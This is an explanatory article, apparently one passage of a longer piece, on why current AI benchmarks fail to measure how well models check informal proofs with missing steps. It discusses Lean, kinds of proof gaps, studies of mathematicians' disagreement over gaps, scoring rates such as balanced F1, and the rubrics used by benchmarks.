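# Why current benchmarks do not measure how well AI checks incomplete informal proofs

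## What it means to check an informal proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows a claim must be true, given facts that mathematicians already accept. Almost every proof in a journal or textbook is informal, meaning that it is written in ordinary prose and formulas and leaves some steps to the reader. Checking an informal proof means deciding whether the text establishes the theorem. Until recently, only mathematicians could do this. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do it too, and researchers measure how well they do it using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers.

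An informal proof is hard to check because it leaves out steps on purpose. The checker (the person or AI system that judges the proof) has to decide whether the missing steps hold. This never happens with a formal proof, where every step is written out.

### Formal proofs and Lean

In a formal proof, every step follows a fixed rule, so a program can check the proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition that the mathematician David Hilbert introduced about a century ago, in which a proof is a sequence of statements ending with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom, which is a starting point fixed in advance, or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B".

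Here is a toy proof of this kind, with letters in place of real statements. Lines 1, 2 and 4 are axioms.

1. P
2. If P then Q
3. Q
4. If Q then R
5. R

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4. A program can confirm this by matching symbols, regardless of what P, Q and R mean. If we delete line 3, a human reader can still see why R holds, but the four remaining lines are not a proof under Hilbert's definition because Q no longer appears on its own line above R.

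Hardly anyone writes mathematics like this by hand. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article in Hilbert's format. People who want formal proofs use a proof assistant, which Harrison (2008) describes as a program that checks formal proofs in its own precise language and can sometimes construct parts of them. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean, a widely used proof assistant, at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to its reference manual.

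Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a couple of lines of code stating that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will not accept a proof of it.

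Someone proving a statement in Lean rarely spells out every inference. They write tactics, which are commands that make Lean generate a stretch of the proof, for instance by simplifying an equation. Some tactics are long, complicated programs and may well have bugs. But as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, a tactic has to output a proof in the basic language of Lean's kernel, the small program at the core of the system, and the kernel then checks that proof and rejects any bad step. To guard against errors in the kernel itself, proofs can be rechecked with the independent checker that Carneiro (2024) presents in *Lean4Lean*. It runs 20 to 50% slower than the original and can recheck all of mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. These checks don't establish whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in a given paper, so somebody still has to read the statement and judge.

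### What a textbook proof leaves out

Compare the usual proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two whole numbers. A textbook might put it like this:

> Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even. Write a = 2c. Then b² = 2c², so b is even too, a contradiction.

Mathematicians accept this without hesitation, and it is nowhere near a proof in Hilbert's sense. A reader has to supply at least the following:

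- Every fraction has a form in lowest terms. (Keep cancelling common factors. The denominator shrinks each time, so the process stops.)
- Getting from √2 = a/b to a² = 2b² takes squaring both sides and multiplying by b².
- The equation says that a² is even, while the text says that a is even. The missing reason is that an odd number 2k + 1 has the square 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd.
- Putting 2c in place of a gives 4c² = 2b², and the reader then has to divide by 2.
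- The text doesn't say what the contradiction is with. It is with "lowest terms", since a and b now share the factor 2.

Each of these is a gap, a place where the text does not itself establish the next claim. These gaps are harmless for anyone who has taken a first course in number theory, but a reader who has never thought about odd squares could get stuck at the third one. Other kinds of gaps are much more serious.

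In Lean, either the author or a tactic has to fill all of them. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman from Proofs and Prompts, includes a screenshot of the beginning of a Lean proof of this same theorem. By line 14, the proof has only reached the claim that the numerator and denominator share no factor, which the textbook version expresses as "in lowest terms", and Lean has marked the attempt as an error.

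Friedman explains why informal proofs leave so much out by drawing on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who accepts only what the argument forces them to accept. The skeptic can interrupt in a seminar, but in a written proof the author has to guess the skeptic's objections and answer them in advance. The author can leave out everything else. Someone who checks the proof later takes the skeptic's role, usually without being able to question the author.

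### Four tasks that people confuse

Judging whether a theorem is true does not require reading any particular proof of it. One can remember the answer, look it up or find a different proof. The irrationality of √2 almost certainly appears many times in a language model's training text, so the model could answer "true" without reading the proof above.

Judging whether a given argument establishes the theorem is another matter. Suppose the author had filled the third gap like this:

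> Then a² = 2b², so 2 divides a². Whenever a number divides a², it also divides a. So 2 divides a.

The theorem is still true, and 2 does divide a, but the rule in the middle of the proof is false, because 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. The error matters because the same reasoning would also "prove" that √4, which is 2, is irrational. Suppose √4 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 4b², so 4 divides a², and by the rule 4 divides a. Write a = 4c. Then b² = 4c², so 4 divides b², and by the rule 4 divides b as well, which contradicts lowest terms.

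A checker who asks only whether the theorem is true, or only whether each equation is right, will pass this argument. To catch the fault, the checker has to examine the reason given for the step. As written, the argument does not prove the theorem, though a lenient expert might call the fault a slip, since the rule does hold for 2 and every other prime number and the repair takes one line.

Grading a student's answer is often a different task from checking a proof. A grader usually has a reference solution, which is a known correct proof, and a rubric, which lists how many points to deduct for each fault, and uses them to give a score. The grader also wants to know what the student understands, so "clearly a is even" might lose marks in an exam on exactly that fact but pass unnoticed in a research paper. A dataset made for one task can easily be used for the other. IMO-GradingBench is a set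 of 1,000 human-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) used 300 of those solutions in its experiments, but required a yes-or-no verdict on the whole proof instead of a score.

Finding a proof means starting from the statement alone, and *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this separately from checking. Its ProverBench has 245 problems for models to prove, and its VerifierBench has 888 finished proofs for models to judge. The two tasks are easiest to separate when a proof has no missing steps, because a checker who has to supply one is doing some of the prover's work.

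### How a benchmark scores a checker

VerifierBench is a fairly typical example of how researchers build such a test. Kong and colleagues took problems from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, a university student contest and textbooks, and had several language models write proofs. A smaller model then judged each proof several times. The researchers dropped the proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts disagreed. Experts with PhD-level training in mathematics discarded malformed proofs, labelled the rest valid or invalid, and marked where the invalid ones go wrong.

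The model being tested receives a problem and a proof, and returns a verdict with its reasons. The simplest way to score it is to compare only its verdicts with those labels. A stricter method also compares the reasons, because a model can correctly reject a proof but cite an error that isn't there. Kong and colleagues use another language model for that comparison.

The evaluation then depends on the labels, including how the experts treated missing steps. In VerifierBench, the experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from local errors, which a minor correction or some additional justification would fix.

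Two rates describe how a checker did. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid proofs that it accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. Take a checker with these results on 200 proofs:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 valid proofs | 95 | 5 |
| 100 invalid proofs | 60 | 40 |

Its true positive rate is 95/100, or 95%, and its true negative rate is 40/100, or 40%. To get a single number, VerifierBench uses balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates. *Hard2Verify* (2025), another proof-checking benchmark, gives the formula:

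balanced F1 = (2 × TPR × TNR) / (TPR + TNR)

Here that is (2 × 0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 + 0.40) = 0.76 / 1.35, or about 56.3%.

The ordinary average of the two rates would be 67.5%. Balanced F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays closer to the worse rate. A checker that accepts every proof has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, so its ordinary average is 50% but its balanced F1 is zero.

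The name is a bit unfortunate, since the F1 score common in machine learning instead combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of accepted proofs that are valid. The checker in the table accepted 155 proofs, of which 95 were valid, so its precision is 61.3% and its ordinary F1 is 74.5%. F1 scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

The example is close to a real case. Kong and colleagues report that, on verdicts alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a true positive rate of 96.4%, a true negative rate of 37.9% and a balanced F1 of 54.4%. That true negative rate was the lowest of the eleven model configurations they tested. The same model had the second-best score on the undergraduate problems in ProverBench, so being good at finding proofs did not make it good at rejecting bad ones.

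These measures leave out how many of the incoming proofs are valid. Suppose the checker from the table receives 1,000 proofs, of which only 100 are valid. At the same rates, it accepts 95 of the valid proofs and 540 of the invalid ones. Only about 15% of the proofs it approves are then valid, although its balanced F1 is still 56.3%.

### Why the question matters now

AI systems now produce research proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model had worked through about 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of about three hours of computing.

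About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, by Xena's count. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. By either count, roughly 400 papers had only an informal prose argument. Reading one paper can also require reading others. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, a famous question about which equations an algorithm can decide, is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release.

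OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formal version could have issues, and the first issues appeared within a day. It withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error that broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The error does not settle whether their theorems are true.

In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton argue that human attention is finite and won't keep up with sorting sound results from unsound ones at this volume. Better AI checkers probably wouldn't satisfy them. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes credible when people read it, criticize it and absorb it into their own work, and they still hold that view. Many mathematicians have started using AI checkers anyway. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new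 normal* (2026) that many colleagues have privately told him they run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

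## What counts as a gap in a proof

A step in a draft that lacks a proof is a gap, whether the author skipped a line that any reader can supply or the whole argument fails at that point. These two cases call for very different verdicts, so a checker who finds a gap must also determine which kind it is.

### Three kinds of gap

Gaps differ in how much it takes to get from the text to the claim:

- An acceptable gap is one that the intended reader can fill with routine work. The five gaps in the textbook proof about √2 are examples.
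- A repairable gap is one where the claim is within reach, but only with a new idea or a different reason from the author's.
- A fatal gap is one that nobody can fill in a way that saves the argument.

Whether an omitted step counts as a gap depends largely on the intended reader and on what is considered routine, and experts don't always agree. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, which draws on 95 interviews with journal editors, reports disputes over whether an argument has substantial gaps.

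It can also take a long time to find out whether a gap is repairable or fatal. In 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that turned out to have a serious gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor got around it about a year later with a different method.

### Faults that are not gaps

A false statement is an error written in the proof, such as the rule that a number dividing a² always divides a, and a counterexample refutes it. A gap can occur even when every sentence is true. For example, a "proof" that lists the axioms of mathematics and then states the prime number theorem, a deep result about how primes thin out, contains no false sentence but omits the entire argument. The two faults often occur together, because removing a false statement leaves the claim that depended on it without a justification.

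A missing hypothesis is a condition that a theorem needs but its statement lacks. For example, the Lean statement that looked like Fermat's Last Theorem allowed zeros, which made it false. The author has to change the statement, because a false theorem can't be fixed by working on its proof. By contrast, when an author applies a known theorem without checking its conditions, the conditions may well hold. If they do, the proof has a gap, because only the check is missing.

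An unclear sentence has more than one possible meaning, so a checker can't yet judge whether it is true or whether the next claim follows. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024) quotes the algebraic geometer Yuri Manin, who thought that, direct mistakes aside, readers have more trouble working out what an author means than deciding whether it is correct.

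### One sentence in three proofs

Consider the functions fₙ(x) = nᵃxⁿ(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1, where n runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a is some constant that the author chose earlier. The proof needs the integral of fₙ, the area under its graph, to shrink to zero as n grows. The author writes:

> The fₙ tend to 0 and are uniformly bounded, so their integrals tend to 0.

"Uniformly bounded" means that there is a single number M with fₙ(x) ≤ M for every n and x. An upper bound is enough because the functions here are never negative. The sentence relies on the bounded convergence theorem. By that theorem, if a sequence of integrable functions tends to 0 at each point and one constant bounds them all, their integrals also tend to 0.

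"Tend to 0" is slightly unclear. It could mean that fₙ(x) tends to 0 at each point x, which is true for every a because fₙ(1) is always 0 and, for smaller x, xⁿ shrinks faster than nᵃ grows. It could also mean that the maximum of fₙ tends to 0, which is false even for a = 1. The first, weaker reading is enough for the theorem, so a fair checker will assume it.

The author gives no reason for the bound. In this example we can see what is going on, because the integral has an exact formula:

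∫ fₙ = nᵃ (1/(n+1) − 1/(n+2)) = nᵃ / ((n+1)(n+2))

The peak of fₙ is at x = n/(n+1), and for large n its height is about nᵃ⁻¹/e, where e ≈ 2.718. For three values of a, that gives:

| a | Peak, n = 100 | Peak, n = 10,000 | Integral, n = 100 | Integral, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.0097 | 0.0001 |
| 3/2 | 3.7 | 37 | 0.097 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 37 | 3,679 | 0.97 | 0.9997 |

For a = 1, the missing bound can be proved in two lines. Each of the numbers 1, x, x², …, xⁿ⁻¹ is at least xⁿ, so nxⁿ ≤ 1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by 1 − x turns the right-hand side into 1 − xⁿ, so fₙ(x) ≤ 1. Omitting this proof is an acceptable gap for a reader who has taken a course in analysis.

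For a = 3/2, the peak grows like √n/e, so no M works and "uniformly bounded" is false. The integrals tend to 0 anyway, and the dominated convergence theorem can show it. That theorem lets the bound vary with x, provided that the bounding function has a finite integral. To find such a function, write t = n(1 − x). Since x ≤ e^(−(1−x)), we have xⁿ ≤ e⁻ᵗ, and so

fₙ(x) = n√n · xⁿ(1 − x) = t√t · xⁿ / √(1 − x) ≤ t√t · e⁻ᵗ / √(1 − x).

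The quantity t√t · e⁻ᵗ never exceeds 0.41, so fₙ(x) is always below 1/√(1 − x). That function tends to infinity as x approaches 1, but its integral is only 2. The gap is repairable because the author's conclusion is correct, even though the reason given for it is not.

For a = 2, the same steps give a bound of order 1/(1 − x), whose integral is infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply. No other bound will work, because the integrals tend to 1. The graph has a bump near x = 1 that gets narrower at the same rate as it gets taller. If the rest of the proof needs a limit of zero, the gap is fatal. If it only needs the integrals to stay below some constant, the author can instead claim that they are less than 1, which is true because n² is less than (n+1)(n+2). A checker has to read the rest of the proof to know whether the gap can be repaired.

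The author's sentence is identical in all three cases. It names a legitimate kind of argument, and its wording doesn't show which value of a makes that argument fail. To tell the cases apart, the reader must do the work the author left out, either by looking for the bound or by calculating the integral. The calculation is quicker but tests only the conclusion, so a checker who relied on it would pass a = 3/2 without noticing that the stated reason is false. In most research papers no such formula is available, and the reader has to check the argument itself.

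### What the author had in mind

The philosopher Don Fallis sorted gaps differently. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, looked at what the author had in mind and had actually checked. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, quotes the three definitions, which come to this:

- The author leaves an inferential gap if the chain of statements they have in mind is not in fact a proof.
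- They leave an enthymematic gap if they don't write out the whole chain. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part.)
- They leave an untraversed gap if they haven't tried to verify directly that each statement in the chain follows from earlier ones by a basic step.

The sentence about fₙ could contain any of these gaps. With a = 1, an author who worked out the bound and left it out has an enthymematic gap, while one who just assumed a bound exists has an untraversed gap. With a = 2, the author has an inferential gap, and probably an untraversed one too, since trying to prove the bound would have exposed the problem. The categories therefore overlap, and a checker who only has the text usually can't tell which applies. They still help explain how a gap arose. Hamami describes them as failures of evaluation, communication and performance.

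For a gap to be enthymematic, Hamami also requires that readers can easily reconstruct the missing steps from shared background knowledge. Pierre de Fermat wrote that he had a marvellous proof of his Last Theorem which the margin was too small to contain. If he really had one, his note left an enthymematic gap by Fallis's definition but not by Hamami's, because mathematicians took more than 350 years to find a proof.

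Other people may have checked a step that the author did not. Fallis calls a step that nobody has worked through a universally untraversed gap. Line Edslev Andersen, in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020), interviewed eight mathematicians about how they referee papers, and concluded that refereeing limits the number of certain intentional gaps in published proofs. When a referee works through a skipped step, the gap is no longer universally untraversed, even if the published text doesn't change. The interviews also support the idea that a gap is acceptable if the relevant experts can see it and still find the proof convincing. Referees may even ask authors to cut detail from the easy parts. But eight people is a small sample. Journals also usually send a mathematics paper to a single referee, who doesn't check every line, so some steps that nobody has examined surely get published.

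### Defining a gap by formal proof

Defining a gap from the text alone would be convenient, because we would not need to know what anyone had in mind or checked. Formal proof seems the obvious standard, and Hamami tries three definitions based on it.

Defining a gap as any step the author has not formally proved would make nearly every step in every journal a gap, including those in proofs that mathematicians regard as complete. Counting only steps that cannot be formally proved would leave far too few gaps. Jumping from the axioms straight to the prime number theorem would not be a gap, because researchers have formally proved that theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle.

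The remaining option is to call a step a gap if nobody can routinely turn it into a formal proof. Hamami thinks this is closest to what defenders of the formal standard mean, but finds it underdetermined because nobody has said exactly what "routinely" means. As of 2014, experience with proof assistants suggested that formalizing an ordinary proof was almost never routine. AI systems have since made formalization much easier, but that doesn't settle the definition, because a step that a machine can formalize overnight may still be beyond the author's intended reader.

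Hamami's more general objection is that a formal standard stays fixed while mathematicians' standards change. In the first proposition of the *Elements*, Euclid draws two circles and uses a point where they cross. None of his axioms guarantees that they cross; the reader sees it in the figure. Readers mostly accepted steps like this for two thousand years, but mathematicians now count them as gaps, which Hamami calls rigorization gaps.

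### When a step is obvious

Some logicians worked on the smaller problem of defining exactly when a single step is obvious. Martin Davis proposed a rule in "Obvious Logical Inferences" (1981). In a 2003 mailing-list message headed *formalizing "trivialities"*, he linked that paper to the computer verification of proofs. Piotr Rudnicki's "Obvious inferences" (1987) proposed a class of obvious steps for use in proof checkers and teaching, along with a procedure for recognizing them.

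Two definitions of an obvious step come from the tradition behind Mizar, a proof assistant from Białystok in Poland. A Mizar author writes a claim, then the word "by", then a list of earlier facts, and the program checks whether the claim is an obvious consequence of them. In *Escape to Mizar from ATPs*, Alama (2012) describes a step as obvious, roughly, if it has a proof that uses at most one substitution instance of each premise. A substitution instance is a general statement with particular things put in place of its variables. Harrison, in *A Mizar Mode for HOL*, summarizes Rudnicki's version in much the same way, with each general statement used only once.

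Every prime greater than 2 is odd, and p is a prime greater than 2, so p is odd. This step is obvious under the rule because it uses the general statement only once, for p. Deriving a < d from a < b, b < c and c < d is not obvious under the rule, because it uses transitivity (x < y and y < z imply x < z) twice, first to get a < c and then to get a < d. Yet hardly any human reader would pause there. Harrison notes that a Mizar author can get around the restriction by listing transitivity twice, and compares this to a mathematician writing "using transitivity twice".

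The rule also accepts steps that nobody would call obvious. For example, the rules and clues of a hard sudoku can be written as separate statements about individual cells, with no variables. The limit on substitutions then never applies, and the complete solution follows from the clues in one "obvious" step.

Mizar itself doesn't follow the rule exactly. According to *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023), its checker tries the general assumptions one at a time, then in pairs, and then stops, without a complete search for a proof. This is partly deliberate, because according to TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure*, the steps it accepts should be neither too strong nor too simple for people to understand. Even so, *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) reports that the checker often rejects steps that authors find obvious, and often accepts steps that they don't.

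A better rule of this kind still wouldn't classify the three cases of fₙ correctly. Suppose the checker has the bounded convergence theorem, the fact that the fₙ tend to 0, and the claim that they are uniformly bounded. The conclusion then follows from a single use of the theorem for both a = 1 and a = 2, even though the claim of a uniform bound is false for a = 2. Proving that claim for a = 1 takes several steps from the basic laws of arithmetic, so it would not count as obvious under the rule, even though the gap is acceptable.

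### The de Bruijn factor

Another approach is to measure how much a text leaves out by formalizing it and seeing how much longer it gets. N. G. de Bruijn, who created an early system for formal proofs called Automath, noticed that translating careful mathematics into it made the text longer by a constant factor, perhaps 10 or 20. Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, named the ratio after him:

de Bruijn factor = length of the formal text / length of the informal text

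Wiedijk compresses both files before comparing their sizes, so long variable names and extra spaces have little effect. For Edmund Landau's book on the basic laws of arithmetic, the compressed Automath version is 155 kilobytes and the compressed original is 42, a factor of 3.7. In Mizar, the factor was 3.1 for part of a paper on finite topology and 4.1 for four pages from a handbook on continuous lattices.

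Wiedijk's later list, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, shows that a factor near four doesn't mean ordinary mathematics leaves out about three quarters of a proof. Its values range from 0.44 for a page of number theory to 8.8 for a page of topological analysis, and Wiedijk suspects that the factor stays near four because people pick texts that suit their system. Other estimates are much higher. In a 2018 message quoted in the mailing-list thread *blow-up factor*, Neil Tennant put the growth from informal to formal proof at two or three orders of magnitude. These estimates may not measure the same thing. Wiedijk counts what a person typed, and a single tactic can stand for a long stretch of proof, which is presumably how a formal text can be less than half as long as the original.

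Even a perfect measure of length would tell us little about difficulty. Alama and Kahle, in *Checking proofs*, point out that most formal systems make the author spell out every step, significant or not. A page of routine algebra can therefore add more to the factor than the one idea on which a proof depends. Suppose an author writes only that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. The missing line is short:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

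Frank Nelson Cole reportedly said that it took him three years of Sundays to find the factorization of 2⁶⁷ − 1 that he presented in 1903, though anyone can check it with pencil and paper. Similarly, filling the gap about fₙ takes only a few lines for both a = 1 and a = 3/2, but for a = 3/2 the reader first has to notice that the author's reason is false and think of another theorem.

The factor also doesn't help someone who is still checking a proof, because nobody can calculate it until the formal version is finished, and by then every gap has been filled. For a = 2, there would be nothing to measure.

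## Why experts disagree about which gaps are acceptable

In the textbook proof about √2, the author gives no reason for the step from "a² is even" to "a is even", and mathematicians accept it. They are less sure about the same step with 3 in place of 2 when it is the whole theorem. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, showed eight mathematicians a proof that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. It was supposedly the work of a student in a first course on proofs, and its core was this:

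> n² = 3x, so n · n = 3x. Thus 3 divides n.

All eight noticed that the last step needs a theorem the student did not mention: if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. Since 3 is prime, the step is correct. Even so, five judged the proof invalid, two judged it valid, and one would not give a verdict.

The experts agreed about the mathematics but were unsure what the student could assume, because they did not know which theorems the class had covered. One reasoned that no teacher would set this exercise to a class that had seen the theorem, so the student could not rely on it. The one who withheld judgment said that the proof was valid if the student had seen the theorem and probably not otherwise, but would have accepted it from Weber. The proof does not show what the class knew, so reading it more carefully would not have settled the question.

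### Validity and how much to write

Two experts who give a proof different verdicts may disagree about whether the argument works, or only about how much of it the author has to write down. One way to find out is to write out the missing step and ask them again. The student's proof needs only a few more lines. If 3 does not divide n, then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, so n² is 9k² + 6k + 1 or 9k² + 12k + 4. Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so 3 does not divide n² either. The five who rejected the proof would presumably accept it with these lines added. But no added step could prove that the functions fₙ are uniformly bounded when a = 2, because that claim is false.

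The test only works if somebody can supply the missing step. Weber also showed the mathematicians a valid number theory proof from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, a journal for a broad mathematical readership. Four of the eight accepted it. The other four could not tell whether one of its claims followed, though one thought the proof was probably valid. None of the eight did research in number theory, and none spent more than 20 minutes on any one proof. A specialist with more time might well have considered the gap routine.

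Readers also differ in what they accept as filling a gap. Weber recorded 225 occasions when a mathematician read a claim they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once, without comment. In 77 cases they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the claim. Only 15 of those reasons were proofs of the missing step, while 33 were informal explanations and 19 relied on examples alone. One mathematician had to judge whether 3ᵃ + 1 always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 if a is even. They checked that 3² + 1 = 10 and moved on. The claim is true because 3ᵃ is a power of 9 when a is even, and every power of 9 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, but checking one example doesn't prove it.

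When experts say they can fill a gap, they sometimes mean they are confident that someone could, and that confidence depends on the field. An analyst in the study said they could trust their intuition about whether an argument in analysis would work, but had to check every step in number theory.

### Who wrote the proof

Six of the eight mathematicians told Weber they would not check a student's proof the same way as a colleague's. Three said students should get less leeway in what they leave out. Four said they were more likely to assume a strange-looking claim was wrong if a student had written it. One of them explained that they would never finish grading if they gave every student the benefit of the doubt they gave colleagues.

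Readers have two reasons to be stricter about gaps in students' proofs. A student's proof has to show that the student understands the material. The author's experience also helps the reader guess whether the author worked through the missing step (what Fallis calls an enthymematic gap) or didn't (an untraversed gap). A number theorist who skips a step has probably worked through it at some point, while a student may not have noticed that there was a step.

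People may not do what they say in interviews, but a later study tested their judgments more directly. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) gave nine mathematicians six arguments, attributed either to other mathematicians or to undergraduates. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. It is not obvious whether a reader should judge a language model's proof as they would a mathematician's or a student's, since the model may be able to state far more theorems than a student but has no professional reputation at stake.

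Graders disagree about how many points an error should lose, even when they all know that the author is a student. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, four professors marked undergraduates' proofs out of 10. On most of the proofs, their scores differed by at least 3 points, partly because it was difficult to judge how serious each error was. Four graders are too few to tell us much about how common such differences are, but one might have expected closer scores on short proofs of elementary theorems.

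### How common the disagreement is

In the largest of these studies, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who rejected it were more confident in their verdict than those who accepted it.

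The researchers then showed the people who had accepted the proof a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most of them still judged the proof valid, so they had not accepted it just because they missed the problem. Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

One argument is weak evidence for this conclusion. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments and got a more mixed result. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer calculation and 39% accepted a visual one, but more than 98% agreed on each of the other three. The mathematicians considered the two disputed arguments atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

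In slides for a talk, Weber (2015) offers a possible explanation for this pattern by describing proof as a cluster concept, which combines several features that usually occur together. "Mother" is another such concept, because the woman who gives birth to a child is usually also its genetic parent and the one who raises it. When different women fill these roles, people need extra words such as "stepmother". Similarly, a proof usually convinces mathematicians, is short and clear enough for one person to follow, and lets a reader fill in every gap. A computer calculation may convince people even though no one can follow it, so two mathematicians who care about different features will disagree about whether it is a proof.

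The 98% figure is good evidence that mathematicians share a standard for ordinary proofs, but weaker evidence that they would agree on how to label proofs with missing steps. Neither study removed more and more steps from the same proof, so they don't show how quickly agreement falls as the gaps get larger.

### Whether correctness is objective

Many philosophers and mathematicians think these disputes have right answers. Weatherall and Wolfson describe, and reject, what they call the Standard View, that an informal proof is correct if it can be turned into a formal one. They quote the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, for whom judging a proof correct amounts to judging that a formal proof exists. Whether a formal proof exists doesn't depend on who is reading the informal one.

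If that is right, then a split vote shows only that some of the voters are wrong. In *Mathematical proof*, a seminar on the study of 109 mathematicians, Giaquinto (2016) argued that the study's data do not support the conclusion that there is no objective standard. This seems correct, since doctors can disagree about an X-ray even though the bone is either broken or not. Mathematicians are also unusually good at settling their disputes about validity, which *Rigour and proof* tries to explain. For example, anyone who thinks that the integrals of fₙ tend to 0 when a = 2 will change their mind after seeing the formula.

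Giaquinto thought the study exposed a major weakness in one argument for the Standard View. The philosopher Jody Azzouni argues that the view explains why mathematicians agree about which proofs are correct. This argument is weaker if they agree less, because the view then has less to explain.

More seriously, the Standard View doesn't settle the disputed cases. The student's argument about 3 and n² can be turned into a formal proof by adding the theorem about primes. All eight mathematicians knew how to complete it, but five still rejected it. They were judging whether the student had written enough, which doesn't depend on whether a formal proof exists.

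Defenders could reply that the formal proof has to follow routinely from the text, but that brings back Hamami's problem with "routinely", since what is routine depends on the reader. They also have to say which formal proof counts. Weatherall and Wolfson mention the philosopher Fenner Tanswell's objection that one informal proof can usually be formalized in many ways. For example, when a = 3/2, we can formally prove the author's conclusion about fₙ using the dominated convergence theorem. Someone who counts that as a formal version of the author's proof will call the proof correct, but someone who insists on the author's stated reason will not.

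It is objective whether the integrals tend to 0, whether the functions are uniformly bounded, and whether a fully written proof is valid. But how much an author may leave out depends on the reader and the purpose. Labeling an incomplete proof "valid" or "invalid" usually involves both kinds of judgment, and if a benchmark gives only the label, its users can't tell which one decided it.

### Two rubrics for the same proof

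One benchmark, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026), does state its standards. Five AI models wrote proofs for its 272 problems, which come from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics, and 48 experts scored the proofs. Each problem has two rubrics, which GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, drafted and the experts revised to match how they would grade.

The course rubric represents a university class. It calls for textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations, and it penalizes advanced theorems used without proof. It gives the dominated convergence theorem as one example, so a student who used that theorem to repair the proof about fₙ for a = 3/2 could lose marks. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems and lets the author omit steps that are trivial to a specialist.

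Both use the same scale, and a score of at least 0.9 counts as a pass:

| Score | What the proof is like |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Complete and correct |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a fact left unexplained |
| 0.75 | One small error that does not spread |
| 0.5 | Several small errors, or a medium one that affects later steps |
| 0.25 | Severe failures |
| 0 | Completely wrong or missing |

A score of 0.9 is therefore a pass and 0.75 is a fail. This cutoff is meant to separate failing to explain something from getting it wrong, but one of the problems shows how hard the two can be to tell apart.

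The problem is about a graph, which is a collection of n points, called vertices, with lines joining some of them. Two vertices are neighbours if a line joins them. For some fixed α > 0, every set of exactly n/2 vertices has at least n/2 + αn neighbours in total. We also have k sets of vertices, W₁, …, Wₖ, each with at least (1 − α)n members. The task is to prove that there is a path v₁, v₂, …, vₖ in which each vᵢ is in Wᵢ and consecutive vertices are neighbours. The path may repeat vertices.

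For example, suppose n = 100 and α = 0.1. Any 50 vertices have at least 60 neighbours, and each W leaves out at most 10 vertices.

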